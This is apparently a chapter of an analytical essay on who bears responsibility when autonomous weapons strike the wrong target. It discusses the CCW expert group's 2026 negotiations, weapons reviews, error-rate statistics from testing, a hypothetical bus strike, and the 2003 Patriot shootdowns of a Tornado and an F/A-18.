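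Under Turkey's reading, the dispute over verbs seems less important than it did during the week. If "must" only restates duties that states already have, it adds nothing for a state that denies having the duty. The word still helps where the duty is hard to deny, as with the duty to repress war crimes, because a government that accepted the text would find it awkward to call such a provision mere good practice. Turkey also said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Investigators from another country therefore could not rely on the report to obtain the software that misidentified a target.

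The chair listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the elements the GGE had agreed on. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The GGE asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in November 2026, to endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. Austria warned beforehand that another mandate limited to discussion would not settle the outstanding issues. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

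Two proposals for a treaty were under consideration in October, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol (a new treaty attached to the CCW) that same year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks.

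The conference kept the two-year timeline Schialer proposed but did not commit to the protocol he wanted. Jurist reported that the GGE is to "elaborate an international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but the conference decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

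Delegates will therefore have to draft accountability clauses without knowing whether they will become law. This may make agreement easier, since governments can accept stronger wording in a text that might never bind them. Delegates may also draft more cautiously, because the same wording could end up in a treaty.

### Weapons reviews

A weapons review is a check on whether an army could use a weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to carry one out when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, and the December draft borrowed this language. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. Ukraine told the GGE that some states outside the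 protocol have effective review procedures, while some that have joined it have none.

Lawyers reviewing a rifle can learn most of what they need from the rifle and its ammunition. For an autonomous weapon, they also need to know how the software behaves in the places where the army will use it, so they depend on tests. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted the GGE's text to call for realistic simulations. The United Kingdom would have required simulations only "when necessary", because other methods might establish the expected performance. Utrecht University objected to deleting the word "variable" before "environments". Its delegate warned that without the word, a state could test a weapon in a few settings unlike those where it would be used.

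The bus case shows why the range of conditions matters. Of the software's 6 mistakes in 400 runs (the 1.5 per cent in the official's summary), 5 involved vehicles with equipment on the roof. If 25 of the 400 runs used vehicles of that kind, the error rate would be 20 per cent for them (5 in 25) and less than 0.3 per cent for all other vehicles (1 in 375). A lawyer who saw only the average might reasonably approve the munition for an area with a little civilian traffic, without realising that the risk depended heavily on how many buses there had air conditioning units on the roof.

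Software may also change after the review. Many delegations therefore wanted to keep a paragraph under which states would review modifications as well as new weapons. They disagreed about how large a change had to be to require review, and the wording in the drafts changed from "significant" to "substantial". The United Kingdom and Mozambique preferred "material", which the British delegate said was more familiar to lawyers who review weapons. The chair adopted "material" throughout on 3 September.

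Somebody still has to decide whether a particular update is material. Retraining the munition's software to reduce its mistakes with roof equipment would change how the weapon identifies targets, so it would plainly need a review, even though its purpose was to make the weapon safer. Retraining might make the software worse at recognising some other vehicle. An engineer might label the update a routine correction, and the lawyers would never hear of it. A state can guard against this by requiring a named person outside the engineering team to approve every change to the targeting software.

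### Approvals in the United States and named officers in the United Kingdom

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires two approvals by senior officials in addition to the legal review. Under the 2023 version, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve a weapon before development. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

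These officials check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Before fielding, the officials consider test results, training and whether trained operators can readily understand the interface.

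The munition in the bus case might well pass, because it stayed within the area and time the commander had set. The senior officials would learn about the roof equipment only if somebody showed them the breakdown or one of them asked for it. Investigators would at least know whose approval to examine.

The directive uses "judgment" rather than "control", and American diplomats have also favored that word. At the GGE's March 2026 session, the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026). Many delegations rejected the phrase as too weak. Good faith is a particularly poor standard for accountability after an accident, because most of the people involved in the bus strike acted in good faith.

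Software that only recommends targets does not need the senior approvals, even if officers rely on it for hundreds of strikes. British rules are broader. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, issued in November 2024, covers AI throughout the ministry's work, not only in weapons. It provides for Responsible AI Senior Officers, named people in the main defence organisations who monitor whether AI projects follow the ministry's ethical principles. Projects with greater ethical risks need more senior approval.

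An inquiry could ask American officials why they approved a particular weapon. A British senior officer would instead have to explain whether the organisation had properly assessed the risks of its AI projects, a wider duty but one further removed from any single strike. Neither arrangement replaces the commander, who alone knows where and for how long the weapon will operate.

Suppliers can also set conditions in advance. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to relax terms that prohibited using its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. When the company refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk", Varella reports. OpenAI then reached an agreement with more limited terms. According to the reported wording, its system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human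 control. This condition gives the supplier less say than it may appear to, because the department can change its own policy. In a dispute after a strike, the parties would first have to settle whether any rule had required human control.

### The problem of many hands

The Dutch government initiated the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body, in 2023. In its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, the commission calls for states to build responsibility into military AI from the start and throughout its life cycle. This is difficult because a life cycle involves many people. The table sets out the decisions that led to the bus strike, adding a procurement officer, a ministry lawyer and an intelligence officer to the people already introduced.

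| Decision | Who signs | What the signature covered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many mistakes to accept | Procurement officer at the ministry | A contract that allowed 8 mistakes in 400 runs | Any limit on mistakes with a common cause |
| Whether the software passed | Developer's head of testing | A report of 6 mistakes, 5 of them with roof equipment | Any duty to warn the users directly |
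| What to tell users | Supplier's technical manager | The operators' manual | The pattern of roof equipment |
| Whether use would be lawful | Ministry lawyer | A legal review that assumed no civilians would be present | A check of that assumption |
| Whether to approve the munition | Approving official | Use in areas without regular civilian traffic | A breakdown of the 1.5 per cent |
| Whether the road was closed | Intelligence officer | A report that civilians could not use it | News of the reopening that morning |
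| Whether to attack | Brigade commander | The target type, area and duration | A fresh look at the road, and the software's weakness |
| Whether to launch | Operator | The settings entered in the munition | The software's weakness |

Most of these people can defend what they signed. The head of testing reported the results honestly, the software met the contract, and the intelligence report was accurate when its author signed it. The passengers died because software that confused roof equipment with radar was used over a road that might have reopened. Nobody approved that combination, since the procurement officer didn't know about the road and the commander didn't know about the software.

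The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He observed that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He argued that officials should still answer for their own contributions, and that it is a mistake to automatically blame whoever is at the top or to blame only the organisation.

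Those eight contributions do not deserve equal blame. The supplier deserves more than an equal share. It had the full test report and wrote the one document that every operator would read, so its omission left everyone further down the table without a warning. The approving official could have asked for the results behind the average. The operator deserves less than an equal share because he had no practical way to discover the software's weakness or learn that the road had reopened.

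More signatures would not necessarily help, because an official who sees seven names on a form may assume that one of the others has checked the difficult part. It would be more useful for the approving official to issue a certificate that stays with the weapon and lists the software's known weaknesses and the conditions of use. The supplier could be liable for leaving anything out. The commander's order could then state that the area meets those conditions and include the evidence and its date.

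Under such a rule, the brigade commander would have read that the software confused roof equipment with radar. She would also have had to write that her evidence for the closed road was a day old. She might still have launched the munition, given the danger to the aircraft. But an inquiry could ask whether launching it was reasonable for someone who knew both facts, instead of trying to work out from eight separate files what she ought to have known.

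A certificate can list only the weaknesses that testers have found. If the software had another weakness that did not appear in 400 runs, all eight people could have signed carefully without knowing about it.

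## Why unpredictable behaviour makes blame hard to assign

Some weaknesses remain even after careful testing. When one of them leads to deaths, investigators will ask who could have foreseen it, and the answer depends partly on why the system behaved unexpectedly.

### Where unpredictability comes from

Machine-learning software for target recognition is trained on a large set of labelled images, and it tends to do worse on things that look different from those images. In 2024 Russian crews in Ukraine began welding sheet-metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones. Software trained on pictures of ordinary tanks might mistake such a vehicle for a farm building. Engineers could retrain it to strike moving sheds, but that might endanger farmers with covered trailers. The engineers could have foreseen that the enemy's equipment would change, but probably not that it would change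 in this way.

Other failures happen when several ordinary problems coincide. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. A British board of inquiry found several contributing factors. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, its flight path fitted the Patriot's broad profile of an anti-radar missile, and the battery lacked its full communications equipment, which could have given its operators a wider picture. Planners could have expected any one of these problems, but testers cannot try every combination, because just 20 conditions that may each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations.

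An enemy will also look for ways to make a weapon fail. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect approaching US Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree, and the robot detected none of them. An enemy could also trick a weapon into hitting civilians, for instance by hiding a radar transmitter among parked buses, and would then bear much of the blame.

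Two systems that each work properly can also fail when used together. As *Law at the Speed of AI* points out, a military system may operate alongside the systems of allied forces, without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. Suppose one ally launches decoys that imitate enemy radars to draw the enemy's fire, while another releases munitions that seek out radars. A decoy lands in a village, and a munition attacks it. Both manufacturers delivered what they promised, but neither tested its product with the other's.

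A system may also change after officials have approved it. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that self-adaptive systems may alter their own operating parameters beyond what operators can monitor or control. Routine updates can have a similar effect. If a drone unit retrains its software every night on the day's footage, and the enemy fired rockets from pickup trucks that day, the official who approved the software will not have seen the next morning's version, which may be quicker to classify any pickup as a launcher.

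Finally, many models are opaque, meaning that even their developers cannot tell why an input led to a particular output. The developer in the bus case knows that five of the six mistakes involved roof equipment, but may not know whether the software reacted to the equipment's shape or its shadow. Opacity does not necessarily cause errors, but it makes them harder to predict. It matters less when the software only advises. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a person overseeing an opaque system still has a chance to prevent the consequences of its unpredictability. If the same system identifies targets for an autonomous weapon, the weapon may carry out mistaken attacks that nobody foresaw and perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

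*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* is pessimistic about how well tests can predict the behaviour of current systems, because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". This is a good argument against relying on a fixed list of tests, but the paper's further claim that it is impossible to measure what people do not understand is too strong. Engineers can count how often an opaque system makes mistakes without knowing why it makes them, though it is hard to know how well that count predicts its mistakes in the next battle.

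### What a clean test record proves

A weapon that picks the right target in each of 300 independent trial engagements could still have a true error rate above zero. If it picked the wrong target 1 per cent of the time, its chance of passing all 300 trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

If a system makes no errors in 300 trials, testers can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 1 per cent. For *n* trials without an error, the limit is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or roughly 3 divided by *n*. At a 1 per cent error rate, an army should expect about ten wrong strikes in 1,000 engagements. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

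| Clean trials | Highest error rate still open | Wrong strikes expected in 1,000 engagements at that rate | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 per cent | 10 | More than 99.9 per cent |
| 3,000 | About 0.1 per cent | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 30,000 | About 0.01 per cent | 0.1 | 10 per cent |

Even at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, then, an army that carries out 1,000 engagements has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of striking at least one wrong target. To rule out a higher error rate, the testers would have needed about 3,000 trials without an error, and they would have had to start again after each software change that might affect the choice of targets.

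### When the battlefield differs from the tests

These limits hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the engagements to come, and both conditions are hard to meet. If the testers filmed 30 vehicles ten times each, the 300 results may give little more information than 30 independent trials would, and the limit could be close to 10 per cent. If only 10 of the 300 trials took place in snow, the limit for snow is about 26 per cent, and if none did, the trials set no limit for snow.

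The mix of targets and civilians matters just as much. Suppose, as before, that the software in the bus case mistakes 20 per cent of vehicles with roof equipment for radar trucks, but less than 0.3 per cent of others. On a road where half the vehicles have roof equipment, the same software would have an average error rate of about 10 per cent instead of 1.5. An enemy who discovered the weakness could raise the rate further.

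Several delegations to the GGE asked for more realistic tests in September 2026, and Ireland said that purely virtual simulations would not be enough. But the chair, introducing his draft, explained that earlier changes had limited testing to simulations so that no battleground would become a testing ground, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. Brazil also warned against wording that might suggest testing in real operations. As a compromise, the ICRC proposed that simulations represent the expected environment "to the extent feasible". This is probably the most the text can require, since testers cannot anticipate everything an enemy will do. More realistic tests will narrow the gap between test and battlefield but not close it, so someone will still have to decide whether the gap is small enough to justify a launch.

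### Foreseeing some errors and foreseeing this one

An army that plans 1,000 engagements at an error rate of 0.1 per cent can foresee that one will probably go wrong, but not which one.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) attributes to the philosopher Andreas Matthias the worry that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine whose behaviour its makers could not foresee. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that foreseeing some errors is enough for blame. If a commander activates an autonomous weapon and it kills the wrong person, the commander can be blamed because they had a choice about activating it and could foresee that a weapon acting on its own might make errors.

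*The Start Button Problem* rightly insists that the commander controlled the launch. But the knowledge that autonomous weapons sometimes err is too general to support much blame. Artillery officers know that some shells land off target, yet few people would blame them for a stray shell if the target was lawful and they had allowed a sensible distance from the nearest houses. If general knowledge of error were enough, every launch would be equally blameworthy, including the most careful ones.

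A more useful question is whether the commander could have foreseen this kind of error. Courts use a similar test in some compensation claims. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords in 1963, workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. The judges held that the foreseeable risk of burns from a lamp was enough for liability, even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

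Whether someone could have foreseen a kind of error depends largely on how broadly that kind is described. In the bus case, almost everyone involved could have foreseen that the munition might hit a civilian vehicle, but only the developer and the supplier clearly could have foreseen that the software might mistake air-conditioning units for radar equipment. An inquiry could avoid choosing whichever description suits its conclusion by asking what each person could have done with the knowledge. A commander who knows only that errors occur can do little except not use the weapon, while one who knows that the software confuses rooftop air-conditioning units with radar can keep the munition away from bus routes.

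A wrong strike is also easier to foresee for someone responsible for more launches. If 1,000 commanders each launch once, with a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target, the risk each commander takes may be reasonable for an important target. But the ministry that issued the weapon to all of them runs a 63 per cent risk of at least one wrong strike. It can foresee such a strike much better than any of its commanders can, so it should have to explain why it accepted that error rate.

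### Whether the launch itself is the fault

A driver who shuts his eyes on a busy street is at fault even though he cannot know which pedestrian he will hit. Similarly, a commander who launches a weapon whose behaviour nobody can anticipate does wrong by launching it, regardless of who is killed. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a GGE draft, took this approach in a clause that prohibited using a weapon whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. In the ICRC's view, that prohibition and the requirement of predictability together implement an existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

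This seems to me the best reply to anyone who treats unpredictability as an excuse.

One approach is to judge the commander's decision to launch, when she had a great deal of control, rather than the moment of impact, when she may have had none. An investigator then has to show only that she had no adequate basis for expecting the attack to stay within the law, not that she foresaw the victims.

The reply is most convincing when a weapon is erratic all the time, but few armies would buy such a weapon. The munition in the bus case classified civilian vehicles correctly in 98.5 per cent of its test runs. It was unpredictable only with a small group of vehicles, and an average that looked acceptable hid this. A commander who relied on that average would have thought she could anticipate the weapon's effects. If she was wrong because others had withheld the breakdown of the test results, the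 fault would be largely theirs.

If the fault lies in the launch, it is the same fault when nobody dies. Another brigade might have released the same munition over the same road a day earlier, on equally old intelligence, and hit nothing. Its commander would deserve the same criticism for taking the risk. An army that investigates only the launches that kill civilians partly punishes bad luck and misses the chance to learn from near misses. Blame for taking a risk also differs from blame for killing 11 people, and criminal law has its own tests for when taking a risk is reckless.

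### How much predictability is enough

If launching an insufficiently predictable weapon is wrong, states need some idea of how predictable a weapon must be. The GGE never settled this. Human Rights Watch complained that one version of the rolling text no longer included a call to "ensure the effects of LAWS are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". It wanted the call restored because it considered these qualities essential to meaningful human control.

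The four terms returned, but in August 2026 the chair suggested removing "adequately", which he considered ambiguous, and making clear that both a weapon's operation and its effects must be predictable. Taken literally, this wording was stricter than the sentence Human Rights Watch had wanted to restore.

Turkey objected that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". Singapore supported restoring "adequately" or "sufficiently", according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon of 2 September. Either word would require a commander to anticipate a weapon's effects, but not perfectly. The testing figures support both countries' positions, since no finite number of trials can establish an error rate of zero.

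Russia's delegate said it was unclear what predictability, traceability and explainability meant and how states would apply them. The delegate said Russia could not agree to mention these terms without clarification, and offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates also said that the group had no agreed technical or legal definition of several of the terms.

Russia's objection has merit, because calling a weapon "predictable" means little without an error rate, a level of confidence and a description of the test conditions. Norway replied that nobody can ever settle every interpretation of a concept, and that these ones gave enough guidance for future work. That is a fair defence of a preliminary text, but it would not help a commander decide whether to launch. Russia's own proposal would not help either. It said that states must consider the risk of civilian casualties, and precautions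 against it, from design to deployment, but should consider other risks, such as unintended engagements and loss of control, only "as appropriate". A ministry could accept a 10 per cent risk of hitting civilians and still comply, as long as it had considered that risk.

Other proposals would have narrowed the standard. China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", citing states' different national circumstances. The United States proposed that testers assess a weapon's reliability. As Pakistan used the word, a reliable system is one that behaves consistently, so software that mistakes every air-conditioned bus for a radar truck would count as reliable. Israel accepted that identification, selection and engagement functions should be "sufficiently" predictable, but wanted to remove the sentence on predictable effects. Engineers can test functions before anyone knows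 where the weapon will be used, but its effects also depend on who is there. This is a reason to keep the duty to predict effects and give it to the people planning the attack, who know the place.

Australia came closest to a usable standard. Its delegate said that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its functioning and effects within IHL. This rightly sets no single error rate for every weapon, because a given rate is much less dangerous in a missile defence on the open sea than in a munition over a main road. It does imply that a commander needs to know the error rate for the kinds of civilian object likely to be in the area, the conditions in which testers measured it, and how uncertain it is. Without this information, she cannot estimate the civilian harm she has to weigh against the military advantage.

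On 3 September the chair kept the disputed terms and added wording on what they mean and require in this context, according to the United Nations transcript. The argument is likely to return when states resume work in 2027. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that states must draft the instrument by consensus, so any state that dislikes a definition of predictability can block it.

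### What the people in the bus case could foresee

The approving official had read that the munition's error rate was 1.5 per cent. This is the chance that the software mistakes any one civilian vehicle for a radar truck, but it could easily be mistaken for the chance that a strike goes wrong. A munition searching near a main road may examine many vehicles. If it examines 40, and the errors are independent, the chance that it mistakes at least one is 1 − 0.985^40, or about 45 per cent. If half of the 40 have roof equipment, the chance is nearly 99 per cent.

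If the road is closed and empty, the chance is close to zero. The brigade commander's prediction therefore depended far more on the intelligence report than on the software. She could have foreseen, without understanding machine learning, that the road might reopen within a day and that a weapon nobody could recall might then meet civilian traffic. An inquiry can fairly ask her why she launched without sending the reconnaissance drone. Her answer, that the delay would have endangered the aircraft in the raid, may be good enough. But she could not have foreseen that buses were in particular danger, and nobody should blame her as if she had known.

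The operator could foresee little except that the munition would keep searching without a link. The developer and the supplier could foresee the kind of error, but not when or where it would happen, and the supplier did not mention that kind of error in the manual. The official could foresee only that some errors would occur.

All of this assumes that the software made the same mistake it had made in testing. If a camera damaged in flight sent it bad images instead, the roof equipment may have had nothing to do with the strike. The supplier's omission would still be a fault, but it would not have caused these deaths. The inquiry would ask whether anyone had tested the munition with a damaged camera, and why its designers let it attack when its images were poor. The camera was on the munition when it hit the bus, so examining it is unlikely to show whether it was already damaged.

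## Finding out what went wrong

A damaged camera is only one possible explanation for the bus strike. An inquiry has to establish what the munition did in its last 20 minutes, why, and whose choices led to it. Much of the evidence will exist only if somebody arranged before the launch to record it, and some may last only hours.

### The steps of an investigation

Investigators begin by securing the system and its records. In the bus case they would copy the ground station's memory before the next mission overwrote it, set aside unused munitions from the same batch, and interview the operator and the commander separately. The munition sent its data by radio, so the ground station's copy stops at 50 minutes, when jamming cut the link. Unless the munition had a recorder built to survive the blast, the explosion destroyed everything it stored after that, including the image that led it to the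 bus.

Investigators also need the exact version of the software and every setting. To prove that the copy in the laboratory matches the one that flew, an engineer can compute the program's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Settings are easier to lose. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper on air defence during the invasion of Iraq, said that soldiers had "minimal" general knowledge of the Patriot system's start-up values and how those values affect the air battle. If nobody saves such values, investigators cannot tell whether a failure came from a fault in the code or a badly chosen setting.

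To reconstruct the sequence of events, investigators have to match every record to a single clock. Even small gaps in the records can mislead them, as may have happened after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes one reconstruction in which the ship's computer gave the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew. When the crew asked about the old number, it belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, which would explain why several of them reported that the airliner was descending. Without a record of the change, an investigator might conclude that they had imagined the descent.

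The sequence should also show what each person knew at each point. After the US-led coalition mistakenly bombed forces near Dayr az Zawr in Syria in 2016, investigators interviewed more than 70 people and studied both the information decision-makers had at the time and information that emerged later, according to Air University. In the bus case, news that the road had reopened emerged later, and an inquiry that mixed the two kinds of information would judge the commander by news she did not have.

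Investigators can then replay the event by feeding the recorded sensor data into the same version of the software. If it makes the same mistake, they can change one thing at a time, for instance by editing the rooftop air-conditioning units out of the image. If the software no longer reports a radar truck, the units probably caused the error. Without the original image, investigators could try pictures of similar buses, but that would show only that the mistake was possible.

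A replay also has to reproduce the conditions at the time of the failure. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* recounts that Army investigators blamed a timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. The same software might have passed a replay on a freshly started computer.

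The next task is to sort the causes, of which there may be several.

| Kind of cause | How it might explain the bus strike | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A damaged camera sent bad images | Images sent before the link failed, and the final image |
| Software | The program took air-conditioning units for radar equipment | The final image and a replay |
| Data | The training images included too few buses with roof equipment | The training set and its labels |
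| Interface | The planning screen marked the road as closed without giving the report's age | A copy of the screen as the commander saw it |
| Procedure | Army rules let commanders rely on day-old reports | Standing orders and the intelligence file |
| Human act | The operator entered the wrong search area | The ground station's log of his entries |
| Enemy action | A decoy transmitter drew the munition towards the road | Other aircraft's recordings of radar signals |

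Finally, investigators link each cause to a decision and to the person who made it. For a software error, they need the contract, the test report and the approval, which show who accepted the risk and what that person had read. Without those documents, investigators tend to look no further than the people nearest the controls. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed the system, according to *Machine Failing*. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers. Safety investigators had found that the design of the ship's touch-screen controls made operator errors more likely, but the officials and organisations responsible for the software were not held accountable.

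### When a state has to investigate

International law requires some investigation, mostly by implication. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people accused of grave breaches, the most serious war crimes, and bring them before a court. Additional Protocol I makes commanders responsible for reporting breaches. Meeting either duty means looking into the facts, but the treaties do not specify how quickly an investigation should start, who should lead it or what evidence to keep.

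A presentation on the Geneva Academy's *Guidelines on Investigating in Armed Conflict* (2019) lists problems with such investigations, including "implicit obligations", a lack of detailed standards and differences between national legal systems. The academy spent five years on the guidelines, with the ICRC as a partner from 2017. The ICRC describes state practice as "disparate". The guidelines offer states a common procedure but are not binding.

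They also distinguish criminal investigations, which establish whether a person committed a crime, from administrative ones, which can cover training, equipment and procedure. The legal duty to investigate is strongest when a war crime is suspected, so it suits the bus case poorly. If detectives quickly decided that nobody had intended to hit civilians, they might close the file before anyone examined the software. An administrative inquiry would be more likely to find the problem with roof equipment, but the state has much more freedom to decide whether to hold one. Human rights law may require an independent investigation of the deaths, though governments dispute how far it applies to combat abroad.

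The duty to investigate largely does not cover friendly fire. The rules on distinction and proportionality protect civilians, so an army that shoots down an allied aircraft by mistake has usually not violated them. Armies investigate these accidents anyway, because they want to protect their own forces and keep their allies.

### Logs and traceability

Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security asked the GGE to add a sentence on operational logs. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026, their delegate called traceability "perhaps the concept least represented in the document" and thought it would matter most in the clause on investigations. The sentence would have kept the substance of traceability in the text even if states failed to agree on using the word elsewhere.

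The United Kingdom had suggested dropping "traceability" because it considered the term so close to "explainability" that the text could refer to explainability alone. Mexico, Spain and Peru wanted to keep both terms.

The British delegate was right that traceability concerns a system's data and logic, not the search for an accountable person. But traceability is different from explainability, and investigators may have one without the other. An engineer may be able to explain why the software tends to confuse roof equipment with radar, yet have no record of what it detected at 70 minutes. A complete log of an opaque system shows what the system did but not why. Cutting "traceable" would remove the idea that most clearly requires somebody to keep records.

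The proposed sentence left the details to each state. A useful log would record the software's fingerprint, its settings, the image that produced each match, the operator's commands and the time the link failed. The British point is a reason to keep a second file with the orders, approvals and test reports.

### The Tornado

The Patriot, which combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers, has two modes. In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist Hawley (2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Patriot's main job in Iraq in 2003 was to intercept ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

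At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry, reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen instantly. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

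The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio relay.

The board had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. This evidence allowed it to rule out some explanations, including that the navigator had switched off the IFF, accidentally or deliberately. The most likely explanation was a power failure that gave the airmen no warning.

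The board named eight contributory factors, most of which began well before that night:

- The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.
- The rules of engagement did not do enough to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft.
- The crew's training taught them to engage early and trust the system, and gave too little attention to false alarms.
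- The battery was operating on its own, without full communications.
- It had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's own IFF had a fault.
- The route home did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were.
- Instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not cover it.

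A separate US Central Command inquiry found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. On the same day, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

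The failed IFF was a cause, since the board believed a reply would have prevented the engagement. But it was the cause that lay in the British aircraft, and someone who read only the American account would not learn about the broad criteria, the missing codes or the crew's training.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, American commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

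On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported one of them to its command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre recorded it as one. Seconds later a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for them. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

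The centre's tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under his command were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post instead reported that the centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. The difference matters because someone who orders a shot has made a different decision from someone who sets off an automatic shot by mistake. The summary's wording favours Hawley's version. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's copy of a 2004 news report, quotes the summary's statement that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for doing so, but gave no details.

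According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relied partly on unnamed Army sources, the crew's display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. An operator could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone did so. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's radar showed the second F/A-18 as a missile. Its officers had more time, examined the flight data despite an order to launch, and held their fire.

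Riggs's sources also said that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, which made it nearly impossible to reconstruct events accurately. That may be why the published accounts disagree even about what the radar detected. Central Command said operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile, but did not explain how. Hawley describes a false track caused by electromagnetic interference when there was no missile. The interceptor searched for one with its own seeker and found White's aircraft. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

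If Hawley is right, tighter criteria for telling aircraft from missiles would not have been enough, because the software was classifying something that did not exist. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot incidents and found "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". It did identify broader weaknesses: unreliable IFF, poor sharing of information between air-defence systems, and largely automatic operation that suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

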